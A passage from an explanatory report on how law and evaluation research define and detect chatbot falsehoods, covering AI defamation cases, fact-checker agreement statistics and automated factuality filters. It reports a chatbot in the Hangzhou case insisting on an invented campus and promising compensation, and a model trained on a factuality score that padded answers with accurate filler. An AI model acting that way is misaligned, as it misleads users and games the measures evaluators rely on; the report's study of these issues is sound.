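- the amount of evidence that experts in the field would consider reasonable

A filter could apply a similar rule by checking whether the system had adequate evidence for a claim before making it. The chatbot in the hat shop would need a laboratory report, or equally good evidence, before it said that the hats block nearly all ultraviolet light. An auditor could inspect the record months later without testing any hats. The record would also show exactly what information the system had at the time, which anyone applying a negligence test would otherwise have to reconstruct.

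Under this rule, making a claim without evidence is itself the offence, so a lucky guess would still break the rule, whereas the negligence test would excuse it. Riskier claims would also need better evidence, because the rule takes account of consequences, which the severity formula of Evans and colleagues leaves out.

Checking evidence still requires judgement. Someone has to decide whether a small study is enough, and experts may disagree. A false claim can also pass if the evidence for it was convincing, as when a reputable laboratory makes a mistake. Advertisers can spend months researching a sentence that millions of people will read, whereas a chatbot may make five claims within seconds for one reader. The FTC also limits its evidence requirement to objective claims about products, but people ask chatbots about all kinds of subjects. A developer might therefore require evidence only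 for subjects where errors are dangerous, and let the chatbot answer trivia from memory.

A filter built this way should label a rejected claim "unsupported". Calling it false would itself be a claim without a reasonable basis.

### When legislators define falsehood

Statutes against false information cannot rely on a plaintiff's reputation to narrow the dispute. Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 uses a version of the reasonable-reader test, defining a statement of fact as one that a reasonable person would consider to be a representation of fact. The statement is false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context.

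Singapore's act does not explain the word "false" further, so its definition mainly adds misleading and partly false statements. A minister who considers it in the public interest can order someone to publish a correction, even if that person had no reason to know that the statement was false. The recipient can challenge the order in court. Criminal liability has further requirements, including that the person knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false. Human rights organisations objected that "misleading" could cover largely accurate criticism of the government, and that politicians would make the first decision. The Court of Appeal upheld the act as constitutional in 2021.

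A 2023 Indian rule let a government fact-checking unit identify online content about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". Platforms that left such content up risked losing their legal protection from liability for what users post. The political comedian Kunal Kamra and several others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where two judges disagreed about it in January 2024. A third judge sided with Kamra that September, and the court struck the rule down.

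The third judge considered the three words vague because the rule didn't define them. He also objected that the government would be judging statements about itself. A better definition would have solved only the first problem. Even if the rule had covered only wrong figures for government spending, which are about as provable as anything in politics, the unit could still have corrected the errors that embarrassed ministers and ignored the ones that flattered them.

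Australia's government proposed a narrower definition in a 2024 bill. Information counted as misinformation only if it was "reasonably verifiable as false, misleading or deceptive" and reasonably likely to cause or contribute to serious harm. The bill exempted satire and professional news. It would have made online platforms responsible for managing misinformation, supervised by a regulator. Opponents argued that "misleading" could still cover contested opinions and that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid penalties. The government withdrew the bill that November because it could not get enough votes in the Senate.

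"Reasonably verifiable" resembles the American requirement that a statement be provable as false. But in an American libel case, the person suing has to produce the proof, and an independent court decides whether it is good enough. A platform that removes thousands of posts a day can't hold a trial over each one, so the same wording could protect speakers far less when an automated filter applies it than when a court does.

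All three governments used "misleading" alongside "false", and much of the criticism was about the word "misleading". A legislature that dropped it would have a more precise rule, but that rule would permit omissions and selective emphasis, as a narrow standard for AI also does.

### Would anyone believe a chatbot?

The first AI cases have barely tested these definitions, because the falsehoods were blatant. The parties argued instead about whether readers would believe the statements, who was responsible for them and whether anyone suffered harm.

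In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT wrongly said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described his case as apparently the first of its kind. He lost in May 2025 without a trial.

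The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it could, and he knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the information ChatGPT had. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the legal scholar Eric Goldman, quotes much of the judge's reasoning.

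This reader is reasonable but unusually well informed. Someone who had never used ChatGPT might have believed the same sentence, so under this approach, whether an output is defamatory can depend on who receives it. The court also counted OpenAI's warnings in its favor. Goldman points out that if such warnings are always enough to defeat a claim, no future case of this kind will succeed. Companies could then advertise their chatbots as sources of information and still defend themselves in court by citing their warnings not to believe the output.

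Judges elsewhere have been less receptive. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware, alleging that its AI invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault against him. Google doesn't claim that the outputs were true. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) reports. She noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement, and that the Georgia court had examined the reader's circumstances only after both sides had gathered evidence. She postponed deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers because it wasn't yet clear who had seen which ones.

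Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google argued that he couldn't call the AI unreliable and also rely on that statement. The judge allowed the allegation because, at this stage, Delaware requires only that it be conceivable. Her ruling doesn't establish that the figure is right or that Google is liable. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over statements by its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025 before any court decided whether Meta was at fault.

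A regional court in Munich went further in 2026, in a case about the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. Search engines have some protection when they only link to other people's websites, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google argued that users could check the linked sources. The court answered that a summary was "a self-contained statement" that readers could understand without the sources, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* adds that the court thought the summaries would be pointless if users had to check everything. Google was contesting the ruling by mid-June, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*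 (So, 2026).

The Munich court's reasoning suits ordinary users better than the Georgia court's. People read summaries to avoid reading the sources, so a company that offers to save them that effort can't reasonably assume they will read the sources anyway. Courts should still give some weight to a specific warning, such as a note that the system could not open the document it was asked to summarise.

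In a Chinese case, a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions in June 2025, and it described a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and told him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* reports that neither side appealed, so the judgment is final.

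The court held that the promise didn't bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot speak for the company. It also found that the company had taken reasonable care. According to HK01's *中國首例｜AI稱提供錯誤信息可賠10萬 男子提告平台求賠償被駁回*, the company had displayed prominent warnings and used a technique that retrieves documents before the chatbot answers. Liang also had no evidence that the error had caused him any loss. Mondaq describes the provider's duty as one of means, which requires it to take reasonable measures to make answers accurate but not to guarantee that they are.

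Chinese providers may face more risk when their AI accuses a named person. A June 2026 video report by 第一帮帮团, *AI凭空编造获刑信息，平台竟回应AI幻觉难以避免？*, described a case that the technology company Baidu lost after its AI invented a prison sentence for a lawyer.

### Whose fault, and whose belief?

Walters would have lost even if Riehl had believed every word, because he couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault. In American defamation law, a private person must usually prove at least negligence, which the court judges objectively by comparing the publisher with a reasonable one. A public figure such as Walters must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. According to the Masson judgment, recklessness here requires that the publisher "in fact entertained serious doubts", so the test is subjective. Masson eventually lost on this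 point. A jury found some of Malcolm's statements false and one of them defamatory, but did not find her reckless, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a program that it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was, which amounts to strict liability. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry. Goldman sees a problem with this comparison, because a dominant company largely sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

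The Georgia court judged the company's precautions as a whole, whereas Evans and colleagues would judge the particular claim. A developer with excellent procedures might still release a chatbot that makes an accusation almost any rival chatbot would have rated as doubtful. The developer could escape liability under the Georgia approach, but Evans and colleagues would count the accusation as a negligent falsehood.

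The table compares the main rules and what they take for granted about the speaker.

| Rule | Kind of fault | Assumption about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence in American defamation law | Objective | Works in a trade with recognisable standards of care |
| Actual malice | Subjective | Has a belief or doubt about the particular statement |
| Insincere opinion, as in Omnicare | None beyond the insincerity, but the test is subjective | Has an opinion that may differ from the stated one |
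| Reasonable basis in advertising | Objective | Can gather evidence before speaking |
| Correction order in Singapore | None | Can publish a correction |
| Reasonable care in the Hangzhou case | Objective | The company, not the AI, owes the duty |

The subjective rules are the hardest to apply to chatbots. When a newspaper prints an accusation, a reporter has written it and an editor has usually read it, so a court can ask what they thought. Nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence about Walters before Riehl did, so no employee could have doubted it, and in that sense the company could not have known it was false. Treating the model's internal uncertainty as the company's knowledge would avoid this result, but only if someone could identify that uncertainty reliably.

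Courts have a simpler route when the company has been given notice. Once a person tells a company that its chatbot is repeating a particular false accusation, someone at the company knows about it, and an ordinary court can judge what that employee did next. The Munich publishers had sent Google a formal demand to stop before they sued, and Google had not replied. But a company can't withdraw an accusation the way a newspaper withdraws an article, because its chatbot may make the accusation again in different words. To prevent that, the company would need a way to recognise the accusation each time it appeared.

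## Do trained human checkers agree on what is false?

Before a company can build a filter for false accusations, people have to decide which accusations are false. Designers train the filter on these verdicts and measure its accuracy against them. If two trained checkers often disagree, a filter that matches one will often fail to match the other, and its accuracy score will depend on which checkers the designers hired.

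### Why 92% agreement can be poor agreement

Suppose two checkers judge the same 100 claims, with these results:

| | Second checker says true | Second checker says false |
|---|---|---|
| **First checker says true** | 90 | 4 |
| **First checker says false** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 claims, which sounds reliable. But each of them calls 94% of claims true, so they would agree about most claims even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would say "true" for 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of claims and "false" for 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, which makes 88.72% agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

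kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.29.

Kappa has the same scale as the alpha scores Liang and colleagues reported, with 1 as perfect agreement. The score is low because ten claims were judged false by at least one checker, but only two by both. Those ten claims matter most to anyone enforcing a rule against falsehoods.

Kappa also depends on the mix of claims. If the checkers had agreed on 46 true claims and 46 false ones and disagreed on the other eight, with each calling four of them true, their raw agreement would still be 92%, but kappa would be 0.84. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023), two researchers judged whether each of 513 statements checked by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, also appeared in a *Washington Post* database. They agreed on 92.8%, and their alpha was 0.80. This was much higher than 0.29 because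 the answer was "no" for nearly a quarter of the statements, so the researchers would have agreed less often by chance.

### The dispute over professional fact-checkers

Much of the evidence about human checkers comes from journalists who rate politicians' statements. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that these journalists' methods are unsound. They objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events happen. In their view, fact-checkers wrongly assume that political facts are unambiguous, and so can only see a politician who contradicts those facts as a liar.

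Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and had given no numbers to support some of their criticisms. She presented a study that found high consistency between fact-checkers. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain this agreement as easily as shared access to the truth. Both could be right, because fact-checkers can be consistent without being accurate.

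Later comparisons have mostly tested whether fact-checkers are consistent with one another. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) describe several of these comparisons, which had conflicting results. Amazeen had used political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) instead looked at three disputed subjects. They found that three fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the national debt, and that only one of the fact-checkers had assessed the influence of racism.

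Lim (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Only 77 statements clearly matched between PolitiFact's 1,178 checks and the *Post*'s 325. The two outlets agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods but less often on statements in the ambiguous middle of their scales.

Lee and colleagues used software to find matching claims in a much larger sample of 11,639 checks by the website Snopes and 10,710 by PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. The two outlets gave the same rating to 69.6% of the 749 Snopes claims that had a match. The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to see why the ratings differed.

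| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| The outlets checked at different times, and Snopes found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

The only contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose his citizenship. Both outlets checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants, but they interpreted "anyone" differently. Snopes thought it referred to illegal immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim "Mostly False".

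The figure of one contradiction in 749 overstates how well the outlets would agree under a falsehood standard, because Lee and colleagues don't count differences of focus as contradictions, and some of these would change the outcome of a case. For example, both outlets found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated the claim that they had "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had risen. If a rule penalised only false statements, the speaker would have broken it by Snopes's rating but not by PolitiFact's.

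Some of the agreement may also be accidental. In their *Matching claims appendix* (2023), Lee and colleagues tested their software on Lim's hand-labelled data, and a quarter of the pairs it matched were not real matches. They checked by hand only the pairs with different ratings, so the pairs with identical ratings may include different claims that both happened to be false. This could easily happen, because most fact-checks find the claim false or mostly false. The outlets also read each other's work. When PolitiFact rated a rumour about the rapper DMX and a Covid vaccine "False", it cited the "Unproven" verdict that Snopes had published three days earlier.

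### Choosing claims and grading them

Fact-checkers differ most in which claims they choose to check. Only about 6.5% of the checks by Snopes and PolitiFact overlapped. This would matter for an AI standard, because two auditors who chose different claims could report different error rates for the same chatbot even if they agreed on every verdict. Auditors could avoid this by choosing claims at random, which journalists have little reason to do.

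Graded scales cause further disagreement. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" down to "Pants on Fire", while the *Post* gave false and misleading statements one to four Pinocchios. Markowitz and colleagues compared the two on statements Donald Trump made during his first term and found a correlation of only 0.45 where both had given a rating. The two fact-checkers agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but statements it rated "Half True" received a seemingly random number of Pinocchios. The *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it "Half True" because he had once received a personal award for donating land.

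Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is false, even if they disagree on how false. Their data partly guarantee this result, since the *Post*'s database contained only statements it considered false or misleading. If the *Post* had checked a statement and found it true, the researchers would have seen only that it was missing from the database. They found that just one of the 64 statements PolitiFact rated "True" or "Mostly True" appeared there, which is better evidence of agreement.

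Comparisons like this will become harder to repeat. The *Post* has since dropped its Fact Checker column, and Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. A standard that took its verdicts from existing outlets would depend on a shrinking number of them.

Researchers can avoid the problem of checkers choosing different claims by giving them all the same material. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. They could label each one true, misleading or false, or say they couldn't tell. All three chose the same label for 49.3% of the articles, two out of three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. Their kappa was 0.38. When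 they rated accuracy on a numerical scale instead, their ratings had an average correlation of 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones.

The three checkers agreed much less than the comparisons between outlets suggest. The middle categories probably account for some of the difference, since one checker may call an article "misleading" when another calls it "false". An article also contains many claims, and the checkers may have given weight to different ones, which is the problem Uscinski and Butler raised.

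### When experts check what chatbots say

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *NewsBench*, tried to prevent most of these problems. The company Forum AI built NewsBench to test how well chatbots answer questions about politics and current events. It checks the sources an answer cites, the truth of its claims and its political neutrality.

The company first interviewed senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders about how they judge political information. It chose panels with different professional and intellectual backgrounds so that the rules wouldn't reflect one faction's preferences. It turned their answers into written guidelines, which a second group of subject specialists tried out on real examples. It then revised the guidelines until agreement stopped improving. The revisions raised agreement on the type of source from an alpha of 0.74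 to 0.82.

Software first divides an answer into claims. Each claim has to make sense by itself, be specific enough to check, make only one assertion and keep its original meaning. The specialists receive the claim with the user's question, the full answer and the date the chatbot wrote it. They look for evidence and must choose "true" or "false". They choose "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicts the claim, so ambiguous claims and matters of legitimate disagreement are marked "true". A "true" label therefore means only that nobody found a clear contradiction. American libel law similarly favors speakers on matters of public concern.

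The table shows how well the specialists agreed on new examples, and how well AI judges matched the final human labels. The AI judges' score, macro F1, combines how often a judge's labels are right with how many of the relevant cases it finds, and gives each possible label equal weight. A perfect score is 1.

| Question | Agreement among experts (alpha) | AI judge's score (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|
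| What type of source is this? | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Does a state control this outlet? | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Is this claim true or false? | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Is this answer politically neutral? | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| If not, which way does it lean? | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The experts agreed far less about whether claims were true than about anything else, including political neutrality. In their introduction, Wilde and colleagues call the guidelines highly reliable, citing "strong inter-rater agreement". That description fits the results for types of source and for neutrality, but not the alpha of 0.39 for truth, which they later call moderate. Even "moderate" may be too favourable, since Allen and colleagues call their almost identical score of 0.38 "fair". If each expert called about a fifth of the claims false, an alpha of 0.39 would mean that two experts agreed on roughly 80% of claims.

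Wilde and colleagues asked the experts for their reasoning and found that the experts mostly agreed about the facts but not about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council's structure has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could find the same speeches and still disagree about whether they justified "most states". Markowitz and colleagues had the same difficulty when they checked ten of Trump's statements themselves. The four researchers were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, one of them believed the statement was false but thought the evidence was too ambiguous for a "false" rating.

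Neutrality may have been easier to judge because the experts followed a flowchart and had everything they needed in the question and the answer. To judge whether a claim was true, they had to search for evidence and decide when they had enough.

### How the AI judge compared with the experts

The AI judge for factual claims, which can also search the internet, was better at confirming true claims than at identifying false ones. Its published averages imply that it caught about three-quarters of the claims that the final human labels marked as false, but that about half of the claims it flagged were true by those labels. It wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the true claims in the test. In the main evaluation of four chatbots, it flagged less than 5% of each one's claims. The test claims were therefore probably harder than usual, and the experts might agree more about ordinary claims.

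A senior fact-checker then reviewed over 200 claims that the AI judge had flagged and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One answer, for example, stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some were still in force. Wilde and colleagues calculate that about 85% of the judge's flags were correct or defensible.

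The review does show that the experts missed some errors. But the 85% figure is more favorable to the judge than the rule the judge was meant to apply. That rule counts ambiguous claims as true, so flagging one is a mistake even if the judge had a good reason. The review also covered only claims that the judge had flagged and the experts had passed, so it could improve the judge's record but not worsen it.

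These uncertainties affect the scores NewsBench gives to chatbots. In May 2026, the judge found at least one false claim in 8.9% of answers from ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), 24.6% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41.1% from Claude Opus 4.7 and 42.9% from Grok 4.3. However, the judge runs partly on GPT-5.5. Since related models tend to make the same mistakes, it may have missed some of ChatGPT's false claims. The ranking also depends on whether the researchers count answers or claims. Claude did slightly better than Grok by answers but worse by claims, with 4.30% of its claims false against 3.62% of Grok's.

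### A step-by-step procedure

Shin, Matharu and colleagues (2025), in *FECT*, report an agreement score of 0.82 on a narrower task. They work for Cresta, a company whose software summarises conversations between customers and call centres. A typical claim in a summary is that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a specific dentist. The checkers only have to decide whether the transcript supports the claim, so they don't need to search for other evidence.

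Even so, two checkers with no instructions had a kappa of only 0.28, because they had different ideas of what "factual" meant. Shin and colleagues then wrote a guide that breaks the decision into four steps. For the claim about the dentist, a checker would:

1. find the customer, the plan and the dentist coverage in the transcript
2. check descriptive words such as "specific"
3. check words that interpret the conversation, such as "chose"
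4. check the relation between the parts, in this case that the coverage was the reason for the choice.

The claim counts as factual only if it passes every step. With this guide, kappa rose to 0.58.

The rise from 0.58 to 0.82 came from removing claims that people could reasonably judge either way. After the checkers discussed their disagreements, Shin and colleagues excluded 84 such claims, 31 about customers' feelings and 53 about relations such as causes, and kept 410. In one case, a customer had written that she was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived, and the checkers couldn't agree on whether this meant she was frustrated.

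Removing such claims makes sense for a dataset that needs one correct answer to each question. It also raises the agreement score almost by definition, so 0.58 is the better estimate of how well checkers agreed when using the guide. An AI standard could also exclude ambiguous claims, by letting checkers return no verdict, but chatbots would still make these claims and the standard would not cover them. For example, the sample answer about the minimum wage claims that a rise puts teenagers out of work. This is a claim about a cause, one of the two kinds that Shin and colleagues had to leave out.

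### What makes verdicts easier to reproduce

Judging one claim at a time prevents checkers from weighing different parts of the same statement. A fixed date would settle cases like the DMX rumour, where a claim was unproven on Friday and false by Monday. Giving checkers the same evidence prevents one from relying on a document that the other missed. JSFactCheckBench, a test that supplies the evidence passage, reports 94% agreement.

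None of these is enough alone. NewsBench fixed the date and separated the claims, but its experts looked for their own evidence, and their agreement reached only 0.39. Cresta's checkers had fixed evidence and single-sentence claims, but their agreement reached only 0.28 until they had a shared procedure. The NewsBench experts seem to have lacked a more detailed rule about how much support a word like "most" requires. Such a rule could, for example, require public statements from more than half of the UN's members. Checkers would then agree more often, though a reader might reasonably think the rule was too strict.

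Fixing the evidence also means that Cresta's checkers decide whether a transcript supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If the customer had invented the dentist to end the call, a summary that repeated her reason would still count as factual.

### Agreement can't show that a verdict is right

Disagreement does reveal error. If every claim is either true or false, one of the two checkers in the example must be wrong about each of the eight claims on which they split. They have therefore made at least eight errors between them, so their average accuracy is at most 96%. The 92 agreements don't establish a minimum accuracy, because both checkers could be wrong about any of them.

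Uscinski's objection to Amazeen therefore still applies, whatever the later studies found about consistency. Adding more checkers helps with careless mistakes. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* took the most common verdict among six professional fact-checkers as an article's true status, and Allen and colleagues warn against relying on just one checker. In NewsBench, by contrast, a single senior expert decides the hardest claims, those on which the specialists disagree. Even a majority of six, though, doesn't protect against a mistake that all six learned from the same source. Choosing checkers with different politics should reduce the bias that worried Uscinski, and some crowd-sourced notes on social media rely on this idea.

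An auditor could test accuracy more directly by mixing in claims with known answers, such as dates from official records, and altering some of them. This would show whether checkers catch a wrong year for the Fair Labor Standards Act, but not whether they are right about how minimum wages affect teenage jobs, because that question has no known answer to check them against.

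## How does an automated falsehood filter work, and how often is it wrong?

Checking a chatbot's claims by hand is slow and expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label claims from AI systems' answers. Labelling each claim took about nine minutes of their combined time and cost about $7.50. At that rate, checking the five claims in the sample answer about the minimum wage would have cost nearly $40.

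Most automated filters use a language model and a search engine. They split an answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself, and drop any that can't be checked. They then search for evidence, give each remaining claim a verdict, and combine the verdicts into a score.

### Where today's filters come from

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models to write short biographies and calculated the percentage of their statements that Wikipedia supported. Earlier researchers had often judged whole sentences, but Min and colleagues split them into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They checked whether a chosen source supported each statement, not whether it was true in general. Human annotators gave the ChatGPT of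 2023 a score of 58%.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, extended the method beyond biographies. It replaced the fixed source with a search engine, which *HalluLens* (2025) describes as a way to check answers against current information. It also rewrote vague claims and checked whether each claim was relevant. Its score rewarded answers for containing enough facts, because a plain percentage favours a chatbot that says very little.

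Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods treat every statement as checkable. Their method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could confirm. It reads the neighbouring sentences at the same time, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. Researchers still use VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses it as the main measure of accuracy, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

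### Turning an answer into claims

The sample answer begins, "Congress created the federal minimum wage with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1936." A filter could split this sentence into three claims: that Congress created the federal minimum wage, that it did so with the Fair Labor Standards Act, and that the act dates from 1936. Only the third is false, so the sentence would count as one-third false. A filter that treats the sentence as a single claim would count it as completely false.

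SAFE sometimes splits a text into too many claims. From a text about Longwood House, it extracted the claims that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, so are the others, so SAFE counts one fact four times.

Splitting can also remove the part of a sentence that most needs checking. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A filter can confirm both the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation. The sample's claim about teenagers has the same problem, because evidence that the minimum wage rose and that teenagers lost jobs doesn't show that the rise caused the losses.

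Next, each claim has to make sense alone. "Congress will raise it before 2030" should become "Congress will raise the federal minimum wage before 2030", and "lower today than it was in 1968" needs today's date. FActScore didn't replace pronouns, so it produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which can't be checked without knowing that "his" refers to the actor Lanny Flaherty. Rewriting helps, but Niwa and colleagues used a language model to rewrite their claims and the annotators still couldn't interpret 20 of the 1,952.

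A filter could skip the rewriting and show the whole answer to the model that gives the verdicts. Niwa and colleagues tried this with six models, and the four smaller ones accepted claims much more readily. One of them labelled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, despite instructions not to treat the answer as evidence. The effect on the two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, was much smaller.

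The filter then has to drop any claim that nobody could check, such as the sample's opinion about what a rich country ought to pay. Often it is less obvious whether a claim can be checked. Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not evaluate the claim that Japan allocates "a large budget" to scholarships for foreign students, because the answer didn't say what counts as large. They could have checked a specific figure, such as 22.2 billion yen.

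SAFE keeps some statements that it should drop, including "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", and its relevance check removes some that it should keep. VeriScore does better but still makes mistakes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 of the claims VeriScore had extracted, and two annotators both judged that 24 of them weren't claims. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore treated bare song titles such as "One Moment More" as claims and marked them as supported.

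### Finding evidence and giving a verdict

VeriScore uses the claim itself as a Google query. It reads the title, link and short extract of up to ten results, but not the pages. This should be enough to catch the wrong date in the sample, because results about the act are likely to mention 1938.

VeriScore works less well for claims that no single page discusses. One chatbot wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. None of the search results mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers, so VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported. Song and colleagues also searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it.

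Under Song and colleagues' rules, evidence supports a claim only if it supports every part, and contradicts a claim if it contradicts any part. Otherwise, the evidence is inconclusive. Human annotators who applied these rules to 320 claims found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and 2.8% contradicted. Because contradictions were rare, the researchers combined them with the inconclusive claims as "unsupported".

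That decision is reasonable for comparing models, but it causes problems for a falsehood filter. The evidence contradicted nine of the 144 claims in the combined category. A filter that reported all 144 as false would have had evidence against about 6% of them.

Min and colleagues had found something similar when they examined 30 statements that their annotators had marked as unsupported. Thirteen of them each contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia. Seven more were missing from pages that should have mentioned them if true, such as a claim that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Five were subjective and one was irrelevant. The annotators had made mistakes about three, and for the last one, Wikipedia was wrong and contradicted itself.

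Here is how a filter like VeriScore might treat the sample answer.

| Claim | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| Congress created the federal minimum wage with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1936 | Unsupported, because sources give 1938 |
| The federal minimum wage is lower in 2026 than it was in 1968 | Supported, if the search results adjust for inflation |
| Congress will raise the federal minimum wage before 2030 | Unsupported, because no source can confirm it yet |
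| Raising the minimum wage puts teenagers out of work | Unsupported, because studies disagree |
| A country as rich as the United States ought to pay its lowest earners more | Dropped as an opinion |

The filter gives the same label to the wrong date, the prediction and the disputed claim, so someone who saw only the labels couldn't tell which of the three was false.

### Combining the verdicts

FActScore simply reports the percentage of claims that the source supports, which is 25% if one of four claims passes. VeriScore uses the more complicated score that SAFE introduced. If an answer has C claims, of which S are supported, then

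precision P = S / C

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

score = 2PR / (P + R).

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full marks on recall. Song and colleagues set it at the median number of claims across all the models' answers to that kind of question.

If K is 4, the sample answer has P = 0.25 and R = 0.25, so its score is 0.25. If the chatbot added ten obvious truths, P would rise to 11/14, R would reach 1 and the score would rise to 0.88.

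This kind of padding does raise models' scores. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with a reward based on the claims that VeriScore marked as supported. When they asked it for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The explanation was accurate, so the answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality.

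Such filler appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers from every training method that produced them, so training on the score wasn't the only cause. Removing claims that an AI judge marked as irrelevant lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the problem, since the human annotators agreed with only 55% of the judge's removals.

### How often is the verdict wrong?

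Amatya and colleagues mainly tested five published methods for training models to be more factual. None clearly outperformed the model without this training, apart from one small gain and one result that depended on extremely short answers. To check the measurements, two of the researchers independently judged whether the search results supported each of the 300 claims, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts.

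The two annotators gave the same label to 203 claims, and VeriScore agreed with them on 84% of these. The annotators confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These percentages imply that about 28 of its 32 mistakes were claims it should have accepted. NewsBench's AI judge had a similar weakness. About half of the claims it flagged were true, according to the final human labels.

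The 84% is also a favourable figure because it excludes claims on which the annotators disagreed. VeriScore agreed with one annotator on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (78%). We may not be able to expect more from a filter while people disagree this often about what the evidence supports.

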